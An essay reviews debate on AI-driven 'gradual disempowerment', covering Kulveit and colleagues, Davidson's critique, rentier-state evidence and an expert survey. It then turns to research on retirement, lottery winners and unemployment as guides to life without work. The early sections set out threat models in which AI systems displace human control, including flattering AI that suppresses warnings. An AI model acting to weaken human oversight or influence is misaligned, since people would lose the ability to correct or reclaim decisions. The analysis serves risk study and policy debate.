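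In the last step, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and they can't recover because they have lost the means to do so. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher they quote, put the chance of extinction by this kind of route at 50%.

People might resist this loss of influence, but competition makes that hard. A firm that has staff check every AI decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, and employers may stop teaching them, which makes replacement more likely. The fall in graduate hiring straight after ChatGPT's release could be an early example, if employers were acting on what they expected AI to do.

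The argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms, and its weakest point may be the claim that states look after people because they need their work. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. However, pensioners vote, and the workers who fund their pensions expect to receive pensions themselves, so this spending doesn't show how a state would behave if it needed hardly anyone.

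### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even in a very wealthy economy.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are prosperous, but AI systems make most decisions and most activity serves AI operations | AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become unaffordable |
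| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture that AI mostly produces | People can't follow the culture around them, or become tools in its conflicts |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out | Laws become incomprehensible, and the state treats human judgement as a security risk |

They compare the relative kind to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach a wider audience, but their cultures remain marginal within the surrounding states. They compare the absolute kind to the situation of cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

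Relative disempowerment is the more relevant outcome for people who still have enough to live on. It would also be very hard to detect. Crime might fall, public services might improve, and people might report being satisfied with their lives, so studies of wellbeing would not reveal it.

### Whether people would keep earning wages

Much of this argument depends on labour losing its value, and economists disagree about whether it would. *Gradual Disempowerment* illustrates this loss with a chart in which wages rise and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the chart resembles only one of four scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

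In their model every task has a level of complexity, and machines can do all tasks below a frontier that rises over time. If $F(c)$ is the share of tasks with complexity of at most $c$, and $I_t$ is the frontier at time $t$, then

$$\text{share of tasks left to people} = 1 - F(I_t)$$

As an invented example, suppose the frontier starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year. If task complexity is spread evenly between 0 and 20, half the tasks are left after ten years and none after twenty. If instead complexity has no upper limit, and the share of tasks above any level $c$ is $10/(10+c)$, half are left after ten years, a third after twenty, and a tenth after ninety.

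People can still earn a lot by doing only a tenth of tasks if the other nine tenths are worthless without that tenth. Labour can keep its share of income this way if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be and the most complex ones are common enough to keep people busy. If there is a limit, machines will eventually be able to do every task, and people will then compete with them at everything. Wages can also fall before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than investment creates demand for the displaced workers.

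Korinek and Suh consider a ceiling because the human brain has finite computing power. The argument against a ceiling is that people keep inventing work. Nottingham mentions the idea that many people now do narrow versions of what a "scribe" or "philosopher" once did.

Nottingham quotes a good answer to this from the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Writing instructions for AI was a new job a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging it. A machine that could already do each of those things could do the new job as soon as it existed.

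Nottingham would like people to escape the ceiling by using AI to become more capable themselves. Trammell objects that high wages are a reason to automate, a point Nottingham finds sobering. As long as some human work remains expensive, somebody can make money by building a machine to do it. Labour's share of income could then fall even if tasks could become endlessly complex.

Another scenario has the same ceiling but reaches it sooner. In the remaining one, society reserves some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even though machines could do them. Enough such jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising, but the amount of lost output would grow too. Nottingham objects to holding back growth to benefit incumbents. But reserving the job of judge would protect a salary and also keep in place a person who can refuse to approve what a government wants.

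### Governments that live on AI profits

Taxes are the clearest route from lost wages to lost political influence. Suppose a government collects 100 billion euros a month, 80 billion from people's wages and spending and 20 billion from the profits of AI companies. A month-long general strike could cost it 80 billion or more. If machines later did most of the work and people provided only 10 billion of the 100, the same strike would cost it at most about 10 billion.

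The government would also have less financial reason to look after people. It now recovers part of the cost of a school when the pupils grow up and pay tax. If its income came from data centres, a power station would give it a better return than a school.

Elections would still give politicians a reason to please voters, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government could more easily weaken elections and civil liberties if it didn't need people's cooperation. AI surveillance could detect a protest before it grew, and autonomous weapons would not refuse an order out of sympathy with the crowd.

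The essayists Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a version of this danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" said to afflict countries rich in oil or minerals. The comparison allows a rough test. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" when it lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs little tax from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues offer such states as an existing example of their mechanism. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers use that income to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army.

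### The evidence from oil and diamonds

The political scientist Michael Ross gave this idea its best-known statistical support in 2001. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. Low taxes, generous spending and heavy spending on security forces seemed to be part of the reason.

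Comparing countries can mislead, though, because a country may have been a dictatorship for reasons that predate its oil production. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that foreign companies had kept most oil profits until governments took control around the 1970s, and that the harm to democracy appeared after that.

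If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. A government that taxed AI heavily would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. One that failed to tax it would be short of money, and the companies collecting the profits would have the leverage instead.

Some countries don't fit the theory. Norway was a long-established democracy when drillers made its first big oil find in 1969, and it has remained one. It kept taxing wages and consumer spending heavily, and it put much of the oil money into a public fund. Botswana found diamonds soon after independence in 1966 and came to depend on them, but it has held regular multiparty elections ever since, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence.

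Resource money therefore doesn't have to destroy a democracy, and countries that had sound institutions before the money arrived seem to be safer. That gives existing democracies some hope, but Norway still needs nurses, taxpayers and soldiers. Oil has removed only a small part of the dependence on citizens that AI might remove.

Two small Gulf monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are closer to the scenario in one respect, because foreigners do most of the work. Their citizens receive generous benefits but have little say over their rulers. The rulers haven't let those citizens go hungry, so these countries look much more like examples of relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment. This comparison is also incomplete, since the rulers come from the same families and communities as the citizens they support.

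### If people still owned the machines

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, accepts that states might lose interest in ordinary citizens. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that a few people are more likely to become very powerful than everyone is to lose power. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to expect the second outcome unless the AI is misaligned, meaning it doesn't do what people want.

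His economic argument is that if machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can copy them so cheaply that competition should push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they became rich anyway, governments could tax them. Their owners could also use AI to invest as skilfully as any machine.

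Davidson thinks much the same about culture and politics. AI may produce most films and essays, but people with money would decide which ones succeed, and others would copy those who visibly flourished. The main AI powers and companies have dozens of leaders in total, who with truthful AI advisers would see that they were about to lose control and have strong reason to cooperate to stop it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

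Kulveit and several others replied in the comments on the essay. Kulveit's main economic reply is that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. It is also hard to own the right assets when technology changes quickly, as England's landed aristocrats found when industrialists overtook them.

Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since wages also depend on law and order. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses her savings won't starve if she can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension might. This seems to me the best reply in the exchange, because it applies even to people who start out rich.

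The same commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant answered that such rules also shut out most AI systems, so the rules would enrich the few people allowed to invest. That supports Davidson's prediction more than Kulveit's.

Kulveit objects that culture forms the tastes of wealthy consumers, so those tastes aren't fixed. He thinks, for example, that anonymous social media accounts in India and Pakistan have influenced Elon Musk's opinions, although the people running them have almost no money. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture, but ownership may not help much if the owners compete to make whatever holds attention best.

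Kulveit also doubts that leaders who keep their titles will keep their power. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in them. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power gently. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. This history shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that the power is lost unnoticed.

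Another of the paper's authors thinks leaders might knowingly give up control. A ruler could accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

Davidson tried to write the most convincing version of the threat himself. In it, about twenty AI companies and several power blocs compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them. Companies gradually stop offering systems that give unwelcome warnings, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. He found the scenario more persuasive than he had expected, but still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power by people or machines.

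The two sides disagree mostly about whether the people at the top would keep control. Both think nearly everyone else could lose influence, so collective influence would be gone in either case. The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy, because sharing out ownership would help if the danger is a small group of owners, but not if owners can no longer direct what they own.

### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

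Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might govern better and give them more of what they want. He compares insisting on human judgement in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make important choices.

Kulveit asks in reply whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, officials would end up approving decisions they had no real part in. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. Davidson answers that leaders could see this coming and change the systems' goals, and that an AI loyal to the state should pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

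People can let a machine make decisions and still keep the power to overturn them, just as a patient who follows her doctor's advice keeps her influence as long as she can refuse treatment or find another doctor. Handing over decisions is much less dangerous while people can take them back. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose that ability without ever deciding to give it up.

### How a panel of experts rated the danger

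Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers, over three rounds from September to November 2025. Experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or something like a lasting authoritarian takeover of the world.

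The panel did not rank loss of human agency among the five most severe risks, so its average severity score was at most 3.44 out of 5, the score of the fifth. With practical, affordable precautions in place, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five, which did not include loss of human agency. Its estimate was therefore between about 5% and 10%.

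One of those five was "power centralization", the concentration of power and wealth in the hands of those who control AI. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.47 and an 18% chance of catastrophe if nothing changed, which fell to 11% with precautions. Nearly a quarter of them put it among their three greatest concerns.

This ranking agrees with Davidson's but supports it only weakly. Five years is a short time for a loss that is gradual by definition. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists in a risk may overrate it, and that their panel had no record of accurate forecasting.

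The category also mixes different concerns. Its definition covers people who delegate important decisions, feel powerless, can't shape a fulfilling life or lose mental abilities. These are more about personal agency than collective influence. The experts' written reasons reflected this mix. One expert gave a 10% chance of catastrophe and named gradual disempowerment as a reason. Another was thinking of suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support or lose their sense of purpose at work.

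### What could be done

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start by measuring human influence. Labour's share of income is one indicator, and they would add AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand.

They also propose limits on AI, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and higher taxes on AI revenue. They expect these limits to delay the loss of influence at best. Complying with any such rule means giving up some profit, which is a reason to evade it, and a country that adopted strict rules alone might fall behind countries where people had less say.

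Other proposals would directly give people more influence. Governments could make democratic procedures faster and more representative, and people could have AI delegates that argue for their interests at the speed of other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more voting is enough, because a culture that had gone wrong could mislead voters. They call for research into keeping a whole society of people and machines responsive to human wishes, and admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

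To reduce dependence on the state, Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI once to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own incomes without the government having to decide each year to pay them. This would make it harder for a government to starve its critics, but it could still confiscate the shares, and shareholders can't disrupt services by striking as workers can.

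He is also inclined to leave most of this work until later, since a gradual problem gives people time to see it and AI could help them solve it. Waiting is reasonable when people keep their power to respond, but here they are losing the bargaining power they would need. Rules on ownership and oversight will therefore probably be easier to win while employers and governments still need most people's work.

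## Does life without a job harm people when no stigma attaches?

Retirement is the largest available test of life without a job and without stigma, because most retirees keep an income and their neighbours' respect. If people need employment itself, retiring should harm them. Paul and colleagues found that retirees have hardly more structure, company and sense of usefulness than unemployed people. Yet the most careful studies often find that people feel better after they retire, and even have more purpose in their lives.

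Some retirees do describe the loss Jahoda would expect. In interviews for *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability*, a former nurse found it odd not to be a nurse anymore, and a woman who had always defined herself by her work now called herself "JUST retired". But a third retiree had disliked the job for years and didn't miss the identity that went with it.

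### Why comparing retirees with workers misleads

Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, compared 558 people in Hawaii and found that the fully retired had less sense of purpose than those who were still working or only partly retired. Retirement may not be the cause. People retire because they are ill, because a husband or wife needs care, or because the job stopped meaning anything to them years ago, and any of these could lower their sense of purpose before their last day at work. Following the same people over time rules out lasting differences between them, such as temperament, but not events such as a heart attack that both ends someone's career and makes them miserable.

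Economists get round this problem by using pension ages. Americans can first claim a Social Security pension at 62, and a full one at some age between 65 and 67 that depends on when they were born. Many people retire when they reach these ages, but there is no reason for their health or their marriages to change suddenly on the same birthday. If their sense of purpose jumps at that point, beyond the gradual effect of ageing, retirement is the likely cause. In the simplest case the calculation is

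$$\text{effect of retiring} = \frac{\text{jump in the outcome at pension age}}{\text{jump in the share of people retired at pension age}}$$

Clark and Zhu (2023), in *Taking Back Control?*, used this method to study how much control 9,158 Australians aged 50 to 75 felt they had over their lives. Reaching pension age raised the share who were retired by 14.9 percentage points. Their results imply that the average sense of control rose by about 0.085 standard deviations at that age. If the whole rise came from the 15% who retired because of the pension, they gained an average of 0.085 / 0.149, or about 0.57 standard deviations.

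The result therefore describes only that 15%, not people who had already retired or who carried on working. Dividing by 0.149 also multiplies any error nearly sevenfold. If the pension made everyone feel 0.02 standard deviations more in control, whether or not they retired, the estimate would be too high by 0.13 standard deviations. This could easily happen, since a secure income probably also reassures people who stopped work years earlier.

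### Purpose, control and satisfaction

*The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) studied 8,113 Americans who answered a national survey every four years between 2006 and 2016. It measured purpose with seven statements, such as "My daily activities often seem trivial and unimportant to me". After allowing for age, retirees scored 0.21 standard deviations below workers. When the researchers compared the same people before and after they retired, the difference shrank to 0.08. When they used pension ages to estimate the effect of retiring, they found that it raised purpose by 0.32.

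The 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.57, so the true gain could be tiny or fairly large. The estimated gain was 0.37 in the first four years of retirement and 0.20 in the next four, though the later estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Yemiscigil and colleagues attribute the gain to poorer people leaving unsatisfying jobs. Compared with the whole sample, people who retired because they had turned 62 were 44% less likely to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, 36% less likely to have a degree and 48% less likely to have above-median earnings. Someone with a dull job would plausibly have little purpose to lose, but these figures show whom the estimate describes, not that better-off people gained less. The estimate also reflects people who retired on reaching the full pension age, who were much like the whole sample except that a larger share were women.

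Clark and Zhu's measure of control is close to a sense of personal agency. It includes statements such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me". Following the same Australians into retirement showed no change in control, but the pension-age method showed a large gain of 0.57. Among men the gain went mostly to those who already felt fairly in control, and among women to those who didn't. The increase could account for about a third of the improvement in health after retirement and a fifth of the improvement in life satisfaction. Fryer would have expected a secure pension to have this effect.

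In *Does Retirement Lead to Life Satisfaction?* (2020), Nguyen, Mitrou and colleagues applied the method to 7,568 Australians aged 55 to 75 and found that retiring raised life satisfaction by 1.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Retirees also became more satisfied with their health and free time, but only those on low incomes became more satisfied with their finances.

| Outcome | Country | Following the same people into retirement | Using pension ages |
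|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | United States | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| Sense of control | Australia | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.57 |
| Life satisfaction | Australia | No significant change | 0.68 |

All the numbers in the table are in standard deviations. The last is suspiciously large. German retirees who went straight from a job into retirement were about as satisfied afterwards as before, and there is no clear reason why Australians should gain a full point. Reaching pension age raised the share of retired people in this sample by only 9.9 percentage points, so the full-point estimate comes from a rise of about a tenth of a point in the whole sample's average satisfaction. The direction of these results is more believable than their size, though it also varies somewhat. Nguyen and colleagues cite similar studies that found gains in the United States and western Europe but no effect in Britain.

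The Australian results are also hard to interpret because both studies count anyone outside the labour force as retired, including an unemployed man who stops looking for work when his pension starts at 65. People who had received government income support were nearly three times as likely as others to retire on reaching pension age. Part of the gain may therefore be relief at no longer being unemployed, an effect the German researchers had already found. This can't explain the American result, because Yemiscigil and colleagues excluded everyone who had reported being unemployed or disabled.

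The gain in life satisfaction also faded, and was no longer statistically significant two years after retirement. The gain in satisfaction with health lasted about three years. People may have got used to being retired. Nguyen and colleagues followed them for seven years and found no sign that they ended up less satisfied than if they had kept working, but seven years is a small part of an adult life.

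### Company and mental health

*Integration or Isolation?* (Atalay, Staneva and Zhu, 2026) found that retirement made Australians more socially connected and more involved in their communities, even though they no longer had colleagues. Eibich, Lorenti and Mosca (2020) found that retirement led people in England, Ireland and the United States to volunteer more often. In European surveys, retirement has no clear effect on loneliness at first but reduces it later.

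These findings are some evidence against Jahoda's view that most people need outside pressure. Retirees are under less of it than at any time since childhood, and on average they volunteered more. They may have fewer conversations than workers and still be less lonely, because they choose whom to see. However, they learned to organise committees and keep appointments during decades of employment, so their behaviour doesn't show that people who had never worked would do the same.

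Studies disagree about how retirement affects mental health. Clark and Zhu found an average improvement of 0.44 standard deviations, most of it among women. Research on ten European countries, using the same method, found no effect at first but a large deterioration later. Nobody has convincingly explained the disagreement, which matters here because people replaced by AI in mid-life could be without work for much longer than any retiree in these studies.

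### Memory

Many jobs make people learn names, follow arguments and solve problems they would rather avoid. In 2010 the economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared the United States, England and eleven other European countries and found that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests where pension rules encouraged them to stop work sooner. They called the effect "mental retirement". Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello later pointed out that people in countries with later pension ages had also spent longer at school, which protects memory in old age, so a comparison that ignores schooling makes retirement look more harmful than it is.

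The evidence since then is still mixed, but it leans towards harm. White, Arp and Coe (2025) report in their review, *Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life*, that most studies find either no effect on mental abilities or a negative one. The results vary most by sex and occupation. Another review, *The effects of retirement on cognitive functioning based on a systematic review* (2025), covers 22 studies that followed people over time, and links retirement with faster cognitive decline and a higher risk of dementia. That link is weak evidence of harm, because early dementia can make people retire.

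Studies based on pension ages avoid this problem but may miss slow changes. According to slides on the review by White and colleagues, published by CEPAR, an Australian centre for research on ageing, such studies often look for a single shift at retirement or soon afterwards. The slides also suggest that occupation matters because people leaving mentally demanding jobs should decline faster if nothing they do in retirement is as demanding. A retired tax inspector might decline faster if she watches television than if she takes up bridge, for example. Satisfaction surveys would not reveal this harm, since people can enjoy an undemanding life while their memory gets worse.

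### Deaths after 62

The most troubling evidence comes from American death records, which the economists Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore used in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018) to test whether deaths rise when people become eligible for Social Security at 62. Men's death rate rose by about 2% immediately after they reached that age. The change among women was smaller and too uncertain to interpret.

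Two per cent sounds small, but most men don't retire at 62. If about a tenth of men stop working then, and all the extra deaths are among them, their risk of dying rises by

$$\frac{2\%}{0.10} = 20\%$$

Roughly 13 in every 1,000 American men of that age die each year, so a 20% increase would mean two or three more deaths per 1,000 new retirees. Fitzpatrick and Moore think the change in how men live once they stop work is a more likely cause than the loss of health insurance. Some of these men lose their employer's insurance three years before Medicare, the public insurance for older people, begins, but that seems unlikely to kill many of them straight away.

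The increase was largest among unmarried men and men with little education. People with little education were also over-represented among the Americans who gained purpose by retiring at 62, so the same pension rule seems to have made life feel more worthwhile for many people while shortening the lives of a few. Both findings can be true because an average gain can hide serious harm to two or three people in a thousand, and because people who died soon after retiring never answered the next survey.

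Elsewhere, the effect on deaths seems to depend on how people leave work. In parts of Austria where heavy industry was in decline, the government extended unemployment benefits so that older workers could stop working before pension age. Andreas Kuhn and colleagues found that each extra year of early retirement raised male manual workers' risk of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points. In the Netherlands, some civil servants unexpectedly got a brief chance to retire early on favorable terms. Hans Bloemen and colleagues found that taking it lowered men's risk of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points.

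The two groups differed in many ways, including their health and the physical strain of their jobs. The Dutchmen also accepted an attractive offer, while many of the Austrians left a shrinking industry and were officially unemployed until their pensions began. The Austrians' experience was closer to what a worker replaced by AI might face.

### Lottery winners who keep working

Unlike retirement studies, lotteries can partly show what younger people would do if they no longer depended on their wages. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues matched players in three Swedish lotteries with official records of their earnings. They compared players aged 21 to 64 who had the same chance of winning a given prize, so only luck separated those who won a lot from those who won little or nothing.

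A lottery prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, was worth nearly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income. It reduced winners' work by only 1.3 hours a week, about 4%, and their employment rate by two percentage points. Their earnings fell by about 5.5% and stayed lower for at least ten years. They were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation.

Some prizes came as monthly payments of 10,000 to 50,000 kronor for 10 to 50 years. Even the smallest payment was about 70% of a typical disposable income, so a careful person could almost have lived on it. Winners of these prizes reduced their work about as much as people who won the same value in a lump sum.

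Most Swedes who could afford to work much less therefore didn't. They may have liked their jobs, or been reluctant to be at home while their friends were at work. A million kronor is also too little to support a young person for life, and most people would rather spend a windfall on something like a better kitchen than live frugally on it for thirty years. The earnings records don't show which of these explanations is right, but they do show that people don't rush to leave work as soon as they can afford to do less of it.

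Winning also seems to have done people good. In a 2020 paper, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. People who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than similar players who hadn't. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Most winners of working age had kept their jobs, so the study shows that money helps people who still have work, but not how they would have felt without a job.

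### How retirees differ from people whom AI replaces

A retiree usually knows years ahead roughly when she will stop working, so she can join a choir or move closer to her daughter first. Someone who loses a job to an AI agent at 43 might get a few weeks' notice. Retirees have also had a career, and many have savings, old friends and a reputation for being good at something.

Retirees' friends are mostly retiring too, which gives them company during the day. Women in the European loneliness data became lonelier at first after retiring if their partners were still working, so free time seems to be worth less to a retiree when the people closest to her are still at work. Someone whom AI replaced early would face the same problem, because nearly everyone she knew would still have a job.

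Most retirees choose to stop working, but many do not. Clark and Zhu report that 31% of Australian retirees felt forced or pressured into retirement, compared with 20% in Finland and 42% in Germany. Nguyen and colleagues cite research finding that German men who retired against their will became less satisfied with their lives, while those who retired by choice did not. This suggests that the end of the job alone did not cause the harm.

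Clark and Zhu describe a German study in which people who lost their jobs when a plant closed felt less in control of their lives until they found new ones, the opposite of what happened to Australian retirees. In a Canadian experiment, researchers offered randomly chosen welfare recipients extra money if they took a job. The recipients worked more as a result and felt more in control three years later. Stigma and changes in income could explain both findings as easily as a need for employment could, because the Germans lost their pay and the Canadians gained some. Still, both findings are reasons not to assume that a 30-year-old would respond to life without work as a 65-year-old does.

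Pension-age studies also leave out the people with the most to lose. They measure what happens to those who stop working once a pension lets them, and in the United States the people who stopped at 62 were unusually likely to have been dissatisfied with their jobs. A translator who loves her work and plans to continue until she is 75 has no effect on the estimates, because reaching pension age doesn't make her stop. If an AI agent took over her work, she couldn't choose to continue, and these studies give little idea of how she would cope.

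## What would change if almost everyone stopped working?

Psychologists have studied people without jobs, including retirees, almost entirely in societies where most working-age adults have one. Some of the harms of joblessness should shrink as it spreads, while others grow. If an AI agent replaced a fifty-year-old translator next year, most of her friends would still go to work. If agents then replaced her friends too, she would no longer have to explain to them why she wasn't working, and they would be free during the day, but fewer people might need anything from her.

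Nobody has observed a rich country where most working-age adults have stopped working. The closest evidence comes from places where joblessness is unusually common, countries where people disapprove of it less, and towns that lost most of their jobs at once.

### Where joblessness is common

In *Unemployment As A Social Norm*, Clark (2001) used seven rounds of a British household survey and found that unemployment hurt less when a person's partner, or others in their household or region, were also unemployed. The pattern was far stronger for men, and it remained after he allowed for lasting differences between individuals. But people with jobs often felt worse when those around them were out of work.

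For *Staying Down with the Joneses* (2021), Howley and Knight looked at much smaller areas, English neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents. They measured wellbeing with twelve questions about mood and coping, scored from 0 (worst) to 36 (best). Where 4% of working-age adults were involuntarily out of work, unemployed people scored 1.86 points below employed people. Where 56% were, the gap was 0.52 points. (These percentages include people who can't work because they are ill, disabled or caring for someone.)

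Only about half of this narrowing comes from unemployed people feeling better. Howley and Knight estimate that unemployed people score about 0.6 points higher in the neighbourhoods with the most unemployment than in those with the least, and employed people score about 0.7 points lower, though the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The benefit to unemployed people was clear among men but not among women. Among people over 45 in the neighbourhoods with the most unemployment, the unemployed scored almost as high as the employed.

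Other countries don't show the same pattern consistently. Chen and Hou (2018), in *The Effect of Unemployment on Life Satisfaction*, found that high regional unemployment greatly reduced the harm of being unemployed in Canada, reduced it somewhat in the United States, and increased it in Germany. Their British results were ambiguous. But Oesch and Lipps (2013), in *Does unemployment hurt less if there is more of it around?*, found that unemployment hurt Germans and the Swiss just as much where it was common, and that people didn't get used to being unemployed. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel found that regional unemployment lowered all German men's satisfaction, but lowered it less for unemployed men. Calvo, Mair and Sarkisian (2014), in *Individual Troubles, Shared Troubles*, used surveys of almost 400,000 people in 95 countries and found that unemployed people fell further behind the employed when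 national unemployment rose.

These results probably differ because high unemployment makes a jobless person less unusual but also less likely to find a job. In Canadian regions with unemployment of 16% or more, employed and unemployed people were about equally satisfied. Chen and Hou point out that these regions have many seasonal industries, so unemployed workers often expect their employers to call them back, and meanwhile receive fairly generous benefits. They resemble the engineers on temporary layoff whom Fryer and McKenna studied. But in one German region with unemployment of about 21% between 2003 and 2006, unemployed people were 0.8 standard deviations less satisfied than employed people. Chen and Hou think pessimism about job prospects helps explain why unemployed Germans fared so badly.

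People with a guaranteed income would have less reason to worry about their prospects, so Germany's depressed regions may give too pessimistic a picture of an economy in which AI agents did most of the work. Even where a fifth of the workforce is unemployed, the rest have jobs and the work norm still applies.

### Where people disapprove less of not working

If the work norm causes much of the harm, unemployment should hurt less in countries where the norm is weaker. Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, tested this in a meta-analysis of 29 studies that followed people over time. In four countries with strong norms (Germany, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland), unemployed people's wellbeing was 0.22 standard deviations below that of employed people, compared with 0.20 below in seven countries with weaker norms.

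That is hardly a difference. The gap in the strong-norm countries rises to 1.25 if one very large study is left out, but that figure comes from six samples whose results vary widely. Gedikli and colleagues also correlated the strength of each country's norm with the size of the harm and found no statistically significant relationship. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of people who live without work, cites this meta-analysis as showing a significant correlation, which overstates the result.

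*Employment status and subjective well-being* (Stam and colleagues, 2018) compared 45 European countries and also found that a stronger norm to work made no difference to unemployed people. Disabled men without jobs, however, were worse off where the norm was stronger. The theory doesn't easily explain this, because one would expect neighbours to excuse a disabled man more readily than an unemployed one.

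Comparisons within a single country give the theory stronger support because national laws and benefits are the same throughout. Stutzer and Lalive, in *The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being* (2001), judged the strength of the norm in different parts of Switzerland by how many people voted to cut unemployment benefits. Unemployed people were less satisfied where more people had voted for cuts, though places that vote differently also differ in other ways.

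Unemployed men of fifty were more than twice as likely to report symptoms of depression as people who had lost a spouse, according to Wachtel, who summarises recent research for the University of Southern California. By 65, when most men have retired, the gap in mental health between unemployed and employed men had disappeared. The paper, *Why Life Gets Better After Age 50, for Some* (2024), attributes the harm in mid-life to the expectation that adults work. As with the German retirees, a secure pension could explain part of the recovery.

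### Towns that lost their work together

Joblessness was ordinary in Marienthal, yet people there withdrew from public life. They were also very poor, but their experience suggests that joblessness can become common without becoming acceptable to the people who live with it. They had all grown up expecting to work.

The same seems to have happened in Lauta, a small town in Saxony, where the cable works closed in 1991 and the few other large employers also closed. Only one in ten of the women from the cable works found another steady job. German History in Documents and Images' *Are Women the Losers of Unification?* (1999) describes twenty of them who met every four weeks in a self-help group. They had company, and nobody in the group could look down on anyone else for being unemployed. When a 56-year-old called them "the losers of unification", none disagreed. Women who join a self-help group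 may be unhappier than their neighbours, and these women could also compare themselves with western Germans and with their own past. Ivanova's *I have never been unemployed* describes how residents of Zwickau, another East German town, still connect a person's worth with having a job.

Shared joblessness may ease shame without protecting people's health. Howley and Knight cite older research that found fewer suicides and suicide attempts among unemployed people in areas of high unemployment. But Chan and colleagues describe a Danish study of plant closures in which workers' risk of dying rose by 79% in the year they lost their jobs. The effect was larger where local unemployment was high.

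All these places lost money as well as jobs. When a factory closes, its workers have less to spend, so local cafés close too. If agents kept producing goods and people had the income to buy them, the cafés could stay open, or at least the town could still have somewhere to meet. Nobody has yet been able to study a town where people lost their jobs but kept their income.

### How each benefit might change

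Of Jahoda's five latent functions, status would probably change the most. Unemployed people feel much less respected than workers, while retirees feel only slightly less respected, which suggests that most of the loss comes from being jobless at an age when others work. In a society without work, people would no longer lose status just for being jobless. They would still compete for it, and some would be admired and others ignored because of differences in wealth, talent or friendships.

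The effect on how people structure their time is harder to predict. If Jahoda was right that institutional timetables leave people unable to organise their own days, people who grew up with fewer timetables might not have this weakness. They might also never learn to keep appointments. Even people without jobs get much of their weekly structure from other people's jobs, since children come home at half past three and friends are free on Saturday. If everyone was free every day, a choir would have to choose its own evening and persuade people to keep it clear, though fewer singers would have to miss it for work.

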